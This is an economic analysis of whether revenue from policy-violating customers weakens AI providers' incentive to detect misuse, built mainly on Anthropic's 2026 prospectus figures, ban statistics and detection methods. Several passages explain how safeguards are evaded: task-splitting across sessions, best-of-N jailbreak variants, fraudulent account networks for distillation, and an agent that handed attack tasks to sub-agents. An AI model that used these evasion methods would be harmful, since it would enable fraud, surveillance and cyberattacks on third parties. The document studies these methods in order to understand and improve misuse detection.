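# Revenue dependence and the incentive to under-detect misuse at AI companies

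## How AI companies sell usage and look for misuse

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money when people and businesses use their models. Some of that use is misuse, meaning that it breaks the provider's usage policy, its commercial terms or the law. The company that collects the revenue also decides how hard to look for misuse, and the worry is that depending on the revenue will make it look less hard than it should. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). When a provider misses misuse, much of the harm falls on people other than the provider and the customer, such as the targets of a scam run with a chatbot.

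### Ways of charging for usage

Software developers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive its answers. The provider charges per token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word, so every request adds revenue regardless of who sends it or why.

Individuals and office staff more often pay a flat monthly subscription. Within the plan's limits, heavier use brings in no more money but raises the provider's computing costs, so a company may even gain financially by banning a very heavy subscriber. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends mostly on pay-per-use customers. In 2025 it took in about $3.8 billion from pay-per-use sales and $789 million from subscriptions, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays foreign press coverage of the draft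 prospectus.

Anthropic's way of stating its growth gives extra weight to pay-per-use customers. Willison (2026), quoting Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, reports that the company calculates its "run-rate revenue" by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. A customer who spent $1 million in those 28 days therefore adds $13 million to the figure, and banning that customer removes the same amount.

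Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms. Such marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon and Google bill the customers they bring in, so some of the useful evidence about who is paying probably stays with them. Resale also makes revenue figures hard to compare between companies. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud partner, Anthropic books the full $100 and treats the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The same percentage of revenue from rule-breakers would therefore mean different things at the two companies.

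The remaining model is advertising, on which Google and Meta built their businesses. Users pay nothing and advertisers pay for their attention, so the abusive customer may be an advertiser. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements.

### What the rules forbid

A usage policy lists the uses of a model that are prohibited to customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a range of these: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means querying a model at large scale to train another model on its answers. Separate rules bar access from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Three of the report's cases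 show how differently misuse can relate to money.

A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as their users, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and roughly 2.36 million messages. The targets bought in-app coins to keep talking. Fraud at this volume generates real usage revenue for the model's supplier.

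In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. One subscription is worth almost nothing to a company of Anthropic's size, so the company had no revenue worth protecting in this case, but catching the misuse sooner would have taken more effort.

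The distillation cases differ because the provider itself is the victim. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, breaking its access rules and terms, in order to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A company has reason to look for this kind of misuse even if it doesn't care about harm to outsiders, so its efforts against distillers are weak evidence that it works as hard to stop scammers.

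### From stored data to a ban

Providers need records of usage to detect misuse. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) observed in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that a provider who bills by usage must already log transactions to send invoices. Those logs record the time and size of each request and the account and network address it came from. This metadata reveals far less about purpose than the content of requests and answers. Providers must decide how much content to keep and for how long. Keeping it can cost them sales, because some customers will buy only under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

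Providers then need an alert, an automatic signal that an account may be abusive and needs review. For images of child sexual abuse, they use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known material. For most other misuse, they rely on classifiers, which are models that score an exchange for signs of a forbidden purpose, and on patterns in the metadata, such as disposable email addresses or traffic through proxy services. Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam operation began with a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Classifiers use computing power on every exchange they score, so providers have to choose how much traffic to score and how good a model to use. Some signs of misuse are also common among profitable customers. Javadi and colleagues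 proposed a high request rate as one indicator of misuse for face-recognition services, because it may point to surveillance of a whole population, but large, legitimate customers also send requests at a high rate.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day, so software must make nearly all the decisions to ban. Human investigators handle the cases that software cannot piece together. The instructions behind the dating apps, for example, read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation exposed the deception or the payments. When an Iranian operator asked Claude outright for malicious code, it refused nine times out of ten, but the safeguards held up less well once he split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks across sessions. Only someone who studies a whole account, or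 several accounts together, will see such a scheme. That takes skilled people days of work, and the company decides how many investigators to pay for.

If the reviewer or the software concludes that a customer broke the rules, the provider can block the request, warn the customer, or suspend or close the account. It can also demand proof of identity, which Anthropic began asking of some users in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The provider loses revenue from the customers it bans and from honest customers who leave because of the extra checks. It can also tell the authorities. When OpenAI finds apparent child abuse material, it bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, and NCMEC passes such reports to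 law enforcement. For scams, spying or weapons work, both OpenAI and Anthropic say they share information "where appropriate", so they decide when to do it. A referral takes staff time and may unsettle customers who thought their conversations were private.

Last, the provider decides what to publish. Case reports help other companies recognize the same actors, but they also show regulators and nervous corporate buyers what went wrong, and a competitor that publishes nothing may appear to have less misuse. Anthropic picks notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse, so readers cannot tell from them what ordinary misuse looks like or how fast the company catches it.

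### Thresholds and errors

The detection threshold is the level of suspicion at which a system raises an alert or acts on an account. A false positive is a legitimate customer whom the system flags or bans, and a false negative is an abusive customer whom it misses. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and a classifier gives each account a suspicion score from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

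| Threshold | Abusive accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Abusive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 70 | 800 | 2,000 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 300 more abusers but also flags 1,900 more honest customers. If each human review costs $20, the total cost of review rises from $12,000 to $56,000. If the company saves that money by banning flagged accounts automatically, it bans 2,000 honest customers. A better classifier would catch more abusers and flag fewer honest customers, but the company would have to pay to build and run it.

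The right threshold depends on what the extra 300 are doing. If they are teenagers who lied about their age, 90 may be good enough. If they are emptying pensioners' bank accounts, the drawbacks of 70 are small by comparison. Missing some misuse therefore doesn't prove under-detection, which means finding less than the company would if it fully counted the harm to outsiders. Anthropic reports that two researchers in state-supported programs used Claude to redesign toxins, and that its biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic left this gap on purpose, because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential and because the same toxin research can yield painkillers. It still closed the accounts for evading its rules on supported countries.

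Under-detection is easy to confuse with two other failures, under-enforcement and failure to report. If the provider in the table keeps its threshold at 90 although a full count of the harm would favor 70, it is under-detecting, and 300 abusers go unnoticed. If its reviewers confirm all 500 of the abusers it did flag, but managers let 150 of them stay because they spend a lot, it is under-enforcing, because it has found misuse and not acted on it. If it bans all 500 but tells nobody about the ones who are planning a crime, it has failed to report, and they can carry on with another provider's model. Under-enforcement and failure to report produce files with names and dates that a court or a journalist can later obtain, but under-detection produces no file on the customer, so an outsider has to infer it from budgets, thresholds and the absence of tests.

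### What a count of bans can show

Anthropic has published ban totals for four half-year periods. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and 690,000 for January to June 2025 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* put the total for July to December 2025 at 1.45 million. The total for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous half-year's.

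More abuse would produce such a jump, but so would better detection, a lower threshold for bans, or a campaign against fake accounts. The last probably accounts for a good part of it, since the resellers who get around Anthropic's country restrictions use accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one it lost. A provider that bans the same actor 5,000 times reports a bigger number than one that shuts him out on the first day. The total also combines serious and minor violations. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts it had banned over the year to March 2026, compared with the more than two million bans it reported for 2025.

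Appeals offer a rough check on false positives. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in late 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. In early 2026 it received 398,000 and reversed 42,000, about 11%. The increase is consistent with a lower threshold for bans that catches more honest customers, but also with a more lenient appeals process. Fewer than 4% of banned users appealed in either period. Operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and some honest users will have given up.

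Other companies measure misuse differently. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079, but gives no total of banned accounts. The roughly eightfold difference in reports doesn't establish that abuse is eight times as common at OpenAI, because the companies' products and user bases differ and OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image. For other misuse, OpenAI counts operations, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Its June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two clusters of accounts without giving the number of accounts in each. The standardized figures that European law requires also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services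 Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can count as several actions and that warnings are included under suspensions. Google's public reporting includes a tracker of distillation attempts, which are only one category of misuse.

None of these numbers comes with the total number of abusers. The provider in the table would announce 500 bans at a threshold of 90, and a reader could not tell whether another 500 abusers remained or another 50,000. To find out, someone has to examine accounts that raised no alert. Anthropic did something a little like this when it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it searched only traffic that it could already tie to such institutions, so the result doesn't give a miss rate for its customers as a whole. Ban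 counts also don't show how long misuse continued before the ban. The Malian surveillance platform runs on local models, and by the time Anthropic closed the account, the platform's author no longer needed Claude to operate it.

### The comparison with banks

Banks have had the same conflict of interest for much longer. They earn fees and interest from customers, a few of whom are laundering money, and they are best placed to notice. The law requires them to look for it by running an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, which they use to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. This includes know your customer (KYC) checks on who a customer is and what they intend to do with the account. A US bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government and may not tell the customer. American authorities can penalize a bank for a weak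 programme without showing that it wanted the criminals' business. AI companies, by contrast, do much of this kind of work under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic's identity checks resemble KYC, but Anthropic chooses which signals trigger them.

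## What a company gains and loses by detecting misuse

The best public figure for the money at stake is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or terms. The company published the estimate on October 26 in the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, and warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. In an amended filing on November 2, it reported revenue of $33.242 billion for those nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Revenue from those customers was therefore about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

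### What the estimate counts

EconoTimes reported that the estimate covers revenue Anthropic booked before it restricted or closed the accounts. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so if it takes three months to catch a customer, it books three months of revenue from that customer. At 6%, the middle of the range, rule-breakers brought in about $220 million a month, so a month's delay in finding all of them was worth roughly that much in sales.

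The total leaves out rule-breakers Anthropic never found. It may also include spending on legitimate uses, because it appears to count everything a customer spent if that customer ever broke a rule. If a firm used Claude for months of ordinary programming and one forbidden project, the total could include its whole bill.

Better detection can raise or lower the measured share of revenue from misuse. If Anthropic bans people sooner, it collects less from them and the share falls. If it finds people it used to miss, the share rises. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026 and expects the share to shrink, but cautions that the estimate may change as it uncovers older activity. A lower figure next year would be equally consistent with less misuse by customers and a less thorough search.

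The estimate also covers very different conduct, from fraud to using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Some outside experts believe that much of it is distillation, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). Anthropic's case reports allow a rough check. In February it described campaigns by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and the later Alibaba campaign added more than 151 million. Those 167 million exchanges would have had to bring in about $6 each to account for half of the rule-breaking revenue, or about $1 billion. An ordinary question and answer costs a few cents, though a long coding session can cost dollars. Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026),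 so the true volume is probably larger. Even so, a good deal of the revenue could come from other misuse, such as resellers who serve ordinary users in barred countries.

Lost sales may be lower than the estimate because some banned customers open new accounts and keep paying. The possible effect on growth is still large enough to explain the warning to investors. If the share was also 6% in the third quarter, rule-breakers supplied about $1.0 billion of that quarter's $16.956 billion in revenue. Without that money, revenue would have grown 38% from the second quarter instead of 47%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter.

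OpenAI would be the natural comparison, but its own share sale filing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders can't get an equivalent figure from it.

### The value of looking harder

How much detection pays for itself depends on a few quantities:

- R is the company's revenue, and s is the share of it that comes from rule-breakers.
- d is the share of rule-breaking revenue that the company detects and stops.
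- m is the margin, the part of each dollar of revenue that remains after the cost of serving the customer.
- f is the share of legitimate revenue that the company would lose to false positives if it detected everything.
- ℓ is what each dollar of undetected misuse costs the company itself, for example in lawsuits, fines and customers who leave in disgust.
- c(d) is the cost of the detection work.

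The company's profit is then

m[(1 − d)sR + (1 − fd)(1 − s)R] − ℓ(1 − d)sR − c(d)

The square brackets hold the revenue that the company keeps: the rule-breaking revenue it fails to stop, plus the legitimate revenue minus whatever it drives away by mistake. Differentiating with respect to d gives the gain from a little more detection:

sR(ℓ − m) − mf(1 − s)R − c′(d)

For each dollar of rule-breaking revenue that it stops, the company saves ℓ and gives up m. It also loses profit on honest customers whom it bans or annoys, and it pays for the extra detection work, c′(d), which usually costs more once the easy cases are gone. A company that cares only about profit raises d until the net gain from raising it further falls to zero. If the net gain is negative from the start, the company does nothing.

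Replacing ℓ with h counts the harm to outsiders in full, where h is the total harm done by each dollar of undetected misuse, including the company's own share. The two versions differ by sR(h − ℓ), so a profit-seeking company detects too little whenever ℓ is below h.

The margin m cancels out of that difference. Revenue from abusers makes a company look less hard for misuse, but the company detects less than it should because other people bear the harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm could depend heavily on revenue from abusers and still choose the right amount of detection. A company that earned nothing from abusers would still detect too little, because detection costs money and most of the benefit goes to other people. Taking the revenue out of the decision should therefore narrow the gap between actual and ideal detection, but not close it.

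The formula is crude in at least two ways. It counts the profit from serving a scammer as a benefit that society loses when the company bans the scammer. Many people would not count that profit at all, and leaving it out would make detection look more worthwhile. The formula also counts only the company's lost profit when it wrongly bans a customer. Including the customer's own loss, which may be much larger if they have built a business on the service, would make detection look less worthwhile.

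### Anthropic's figures in the formula

Two of the quantities have public estimates. The margin can be estimated from the first half of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

The margin is about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, the same figure as in the headline of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If s, the share of revenue that comes from rule-breaking, is 6%, then rule-breaking revenue is about $2.0 billion and legitimate revenue is about $31.2 billion.

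The other values are assumptions. In this example, full detection would cost the company 1% of its legitimate revenue. Each dollar of revenue from undetected misuse would cost the company 20 cents and cause $3 of harm in total. Catching another ten percentage points of the misuse would take $20 million of work. Those ten points correspond to $200 million of rule-breaking revenue.

| Effect of ten more points of detection ($ million, rounded) | Company's own count | Full count |
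|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (assumed 20 cents or $3 per dollar) | +40 | +600 |
| Profit lost on rule-breakers | −170 | −170 |
| Profit lost on honest customers (assumed 1%) | −27 | −27 |
| Cost of the work (assumed) | −20 | −20 |
| Net | −177 | +383 |

Under these assumptions, the extra detection is clearly worth doing, but the company loses $177 million by doing it. The company would break even only if each dollar of undetected misuse cost it about $1.08. At that rate, leaving all $2.0 billion undetected would cost it nearly $2.2 billion, equal to the profit on about 8% of its honest business. At the assumed rate of 20 cents per dollar, the cost would equal the profit on about 1.5% of that business.

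Even a 1% false-positive rate matters, because honest customers bring in much more revenue than abusers. At 5%, the break-even cost rises to about $1.60 per dollar. Once f passes roughly 6.4%, the company loses more profit from honest customers than from the abusers it meant to remove. A better classifier therefore makes the company more willing to look for misuse, as well as saving reviewers' time.

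The 85% margin is also open to dispute. Rijo reported that computing and infrastructure took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, which would leave a margin of 52% and a break-even cost of about 70 cents. But that spending includes training new models, and banning a customer doesn't reduce training costs. The 85% is closer to the right figure for this decision, at least while the company isn't short of computing power.

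Given these numbers, a company that sought only profit would do almost no detection. Yet Anthropic bans millions of accounts. Either much of the misuse costs it far more than 20 cents on the dollar, or the bans mostly hit accounts that bring in little money, or its managers care about something besides profit. All three are probably true to some extent.

### Abusers who cost more than they pay

The conflict disappears when m is negative, as it can be for a very heavy user on a flat subscription. If the user pays $200 a month and uses $300 of computing, m is minus 50%, and a ban saves the company money even if ℓ is zero. But this gives the company a reason to look for heavy use, which is a poor guide to harm. A search for expensive subscribers would have missed the consultant in Mali who wrote surveillance software on a single subscription.

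A company has a clearer reason to detect misuse by people who never pay. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, describes attackers who open many accounts to use up free trials, and cites research by the payments company Stripe linking more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to this abuse. Singh is a Stripe executive and Stripe sells tools against this kind of fraud, so the figure comes from an interested party. It also measures sign-ups rather than money lost. Still, the underlying point is sound, because each free token costs the provider money that it will never recover.

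Whether a provider loses money from stolen credentials depends on what was stolen. If a thief pays with a stolen card, the bank usually reverses the payment, and the provider isn't paid for the service it gave. If the thief uses an API key stolen from a paying customer, the provider bills that customer and loses money only if it agrees to a refund. Its main reason to look for this kind of theft is to keep the customer's business.

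Scarce computing capacity could remove the conflict on a much larger scale. If honest customers are waiting and the company cannot get more chips, it can ban a scammer and sell the same capacity to one of them. It then loses no profit from bans, whether or not they are correct. In the worked example, the only remaining cost is the $20 million for the detection work, so with $40 million of savings the company gains $20 million overall.

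Anthropic has been in something like this position. It told investors that it had sought more computing resources than cloud providers would supply (VentureBeat, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

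But if the company can still make a profit on expensive capacity, it would rather rent more machines and keep both the scammer and the honest customer. If short-term capacity doubles the cost of serving a customer from 15 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue, the margin is still 70%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that it was competing for customers at least as much as turning them away.

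The relief may also be temporary. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it must pay for much of that capacity whether or not anyone uses it. If demand falls short once the machines arrive, banning a customer saves the company almost nothing, because nearly all of that customer's revenue is profit. The financial reason to tolerate abusers would be strongest in a slump, when the detection budget would also be easiest to cut.

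### Copying and fraud

Distillation has a high ℓ. A rival who trains on Claude's answers can acquire its abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost", as Anthropic put it, and sell a cheaper substitute to Anthropic's own customers. Anthropic may lose sales for years after the distiller's one-time payment for tokens.

In a hypothetical case, distillers and scammers each spend $100 million with the company. The distillers will eventually cost the company $300 million in lost business. The scammers take $300 million from their victims and cost the company $20 million. An outsider who counted all harm equally would give both groups the same priority. But before paying for any detection, the company gains $215 million by stopping the distillers ($300 million saved, minus $85 million of profit) and loses $65 million by stopping the scammers. If it has one team of investigators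 to assign, it makes more money by assigning them to the distillers.

Anthropic argues that distillation also harms the public, because the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using a model to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. American agencies share at least part of this concern, and accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on September 8, 2026. So work against distillers also benefits the public. Some of it helps against other abusers too, because tools that link thousands of fake accounts to one operator will find a scam ring as readily as a rival laboratory.

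If half of the 5% to 7% of revenue came from distillers, Anthropic had a selfish reason to stop that half, and its conflict of interest concerned only the other half, about $1 billion. Anthropic may also have expanded detection in August and September to protect its own product, since the Alibaba campaign had run until July. A breakdown of the estimate by type of misuse, with the average time Anthropic took to catch each type, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

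### Large customers and cloud partners

Losing a single large customer can sharply reduce revenue, which the formula misses because it treats lost revenue as a smooth quantity. According to Fried, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They brought in $8.3 billion, or nearly $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic about as much revenue as the low estimate for all the rule-breakers combined. Below them, roughly 250 customers each spent at least $10 million over twelve months, and more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million.

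A sensible company would not let software ban large customers automatically. It would send the alert to a person, who would probably talk to the account manager, who knows what the account is worth. Small accounts get no such care because wrongly banning one costs the company almost nothing. Given these differences in revenue, we would expect too many wrongful bans among small customers and too much leniency toward large ones, though this is a prediction and not a finding about Anthropic. That leniency would be a failure to enforce the rules as much as a failure to detect misuse.

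Current spending also understates what a customer is worth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. An employee who suspends a $1 million account may therefore be giving up much more than $1 million in future revenue.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which have their own financial reasons not to pursue any evidence they hold about a suspicious customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn a fee on these sales and also sell the computing behind them. All three own stakes in Anthropic too. Rijo reported that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake than it earned from advertising.

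Two things work against this. The same partners sell competing models, so a customer whom Anthropic bans may switch products within the same marketplace, in which case the partner loses little. Anthropic also keeps less of each marketplace dollar than the 85% margin suggests, because that margin excludes the partner's cut, which Anthropic pays from its sales and partnership budget. That budget was $3.17 billion in the first half of the year, about a fifth of revenue, although partners' fees were only part of it.

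### Reasons to think the incentive is weak

The revenue from rule-breakers may be too small to matter to Anthropic, which can afford to lose all of it. The company's total revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than twice what rule-breakers brought in over nine months. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

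A company that can afford to lose revenue can still care about losing it, and one about to sell shares has unusual reasons to care. Anthropic wrote of its computing commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Investors have discussed a valuation of $2 trillion. Third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, so at that valuation each dollar of yearly revenue would support almost $30 of share value. Investors will presumably pay less for revenue they know comes from rule-breakers, which is one benefit of the disclosure, but they can apply that discount only to misuse the company has found and reported.

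Trust among business customers is a better reason for optimism. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A bank or hospital that came to see Claude as a tool for criminals could leave within weeks. By the earlier calculation, this risk alone would justify the extra detection if the company feared losing about 8% of its honest business. A major scandal could plausibly cause a loss that large.

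Fear of scandal gives a company a reason to detect misuse only if outsiders can trace the misuse back to it. If victims and journalists do so in one case out of ten, a scandal that would cost the company $2 for each dollar of misuse has an expected cost of 20 cents. Most people who lose money to a chatbot posing as a romantic partner will never learn which company's model wrote the messages.

Legal risk works in a similar way. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a demand for information that covers product safety and security, among other subjects. Anthropic has also warned that losses from a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Such risks raise ℓ, but a company can't pay out more than it has, so for the very worst outcomes ℓ stays below h however strict the law is. In some areas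 of law, liability also grows with what a company knows, which can make looking for misuse seem like the more dangerous choice.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is supposed to help. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Directors who took this seriously would add part of the harm to outsiders to ℓ in the formula. With the assumed values, the extra detection would look worthwhile if they weighed a dollar of harm to a stranger at about 31 cents of profit or more, which is a modest requirement. But the duty does not specify how much weight directors must give to outsiders, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so the scam victims cannot.

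Anthropic's conduct somewhat supports the optimistic view. It tightened enforcement in the months before a share sale, when losing revenue does the most damage, and told investors that this could slow its growth. The support is limited because securities law punishes companies that hide important facts from investors, and because by August the company had already booked most of the year's revenue from use that broke its rules.

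### When banned customers go elsewhere

A scammer banned from one service can open an account with another. If four out of five do so and carry on as before, a ban prevents 60 cents of harm per dollar of revenue, not the $3 assumed above. The company's own legal and reputational risk still passes to a competitor, so the company can truthfully report progress even though most of the harm continues.

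Managers can excuse keeping a customer who misuses the model by saying that the customer would find another model anyway, so the company may as well keep the revenue. That holds only if the alternative is equally good and easy to reach. Switching takes time, a weaker model writes worse malware, and the next provider may also be looking for misuse. If all the major providers tightened their rules together, or told one another whom they had banned, each ban would prevent more harm. No company can do this alone, and the laxest one collects the revenue that the others give up.

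Competition also makes it more expensive to ban honest customers by mistake. A developer who loses an account can switch to a rival's model within hours and may never return. A provider that fears this will raise its detection threshold, which lets more abusers through. On the other hand, competition tends to push prices down, and with a thinner margin the provider gives up less profit when it bans an abuser. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

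### What economists' models add

Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier study a closely related problem in *Holding Platforms Liable* (2021). In their model, a platform connects firms with users, and some of the firms are harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the damage they do, making them liable can keep them away without any effort by the platform. If they have too few assets to be worth suing, it becomes useful to hold the platform liable. This gives the platform a reason to raise its price, which drives away some harmful firms, and to spend money on finding and removing the rest.

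Scam crews with fake accounts and foreign addresses fit the second case well. A higher price is unlikely to deter them, since a scammer who makes $10 from every dollar spent on tokens will pay more than many honest customers can, so detection is the remaining option.

Hua and Spier also find that the best level of liability may be less than the full harm. The formula above suggests one reason. A provider that bans a customer loses only its own margin, while the customer may lose far more, so a provider liable for all the harm could become too quick to ban. The right level in their analysis also depends on how strongly platforms compete and on whether the victims are the firms' own customers or bystanders. Customers who expect harm will avoid the platform or pay less, so the platform loses revenue even without a lawsuit. Harm to bystanders doesn't reduce its revenue in this way. Most victims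 of AI misuse are bystanders rather than the provider's customers, which strengthens the case for liability.

How a company charges also affects what it gains from moderation. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Yi Liu, Pinar Yildirim and Z. John Zhang, 2022) compares social networks funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions. Both kinds may remove extreme posts purely out of self-interest, because removal attracts users who dislike such posts. But in the paper's model, better moderation technology always benefits the subscription network and doesn't necessarily benefit the advertising one. A subscription network can charge more when people enjoy the service more, whereas an advertising network gains only if its audience grows.

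Like a social network funded by advertising, an AI provider that charges per token earns more when people use it more, so it may not build the best misuse classifier it can, even if the technology exists. Users of a social network see the extreme posts and may leave because of them, but a business that uses Claude to sort its invoices never sees the scammer on the next account. Keeping users is a large part of why a social network removes abuse, and this self-interested reason is much weaker for an AI provider.

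## Customers who refuse monitoring and the dispute over data retention

A business that uses Claude to sort invoices will notice if Anthropic starts keeping copies of them, but it may never learn about a scammer using another account. Many large companies buy AI services only under zero data retention (ZDR), so a provider that retains data to detect more misuse risks losing honest customers as well as abusive ones. Anthropic took that risk in June 2026, when it overrode existing ZDR contracts for its most capable models.

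### What one request doesn't reveal

Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't end all monitoring. Under its older ZDR contracts, Anthropic runs each request through its classifiers, discards the text and keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy. Those results are enough to expose some persistent attackers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, but the account would probably also trigger a suspicious number of alerts.

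Stored results help much less when an attacker splits the job into harmless-looking requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Suppose each question gets a suspicion score of 20 out of 100. People who defend networks routinely ask both questions, so their scores would look the same as the attacker's. To tell them apart, a system has to compare the text of the two conversations, so somebody has to store the first until the second arrives.

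Anthropic has found attacks of this kind. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why honest customers want nothing stored

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, based on talks with more than 100 companies, gives two reasons customers object to data retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They may also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts if another company starts to hold their data.

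Thieves can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose data it had never stored, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Software firms also worry that the company holding their code and plans may be a competitor.

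None of this suggests that the customer has something to hide. But zero data retention also suits customers who do, and a provider can't tell from the request alone which kind of customer is asking.

### The June rule

From June 9, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos only to approved partners and sold Fable, which has extra safeguards, to everyone. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including other companies' clouds, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out zero data retention (ZDR) on all of them. Approved Anthropic reviewers could read a conversation if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

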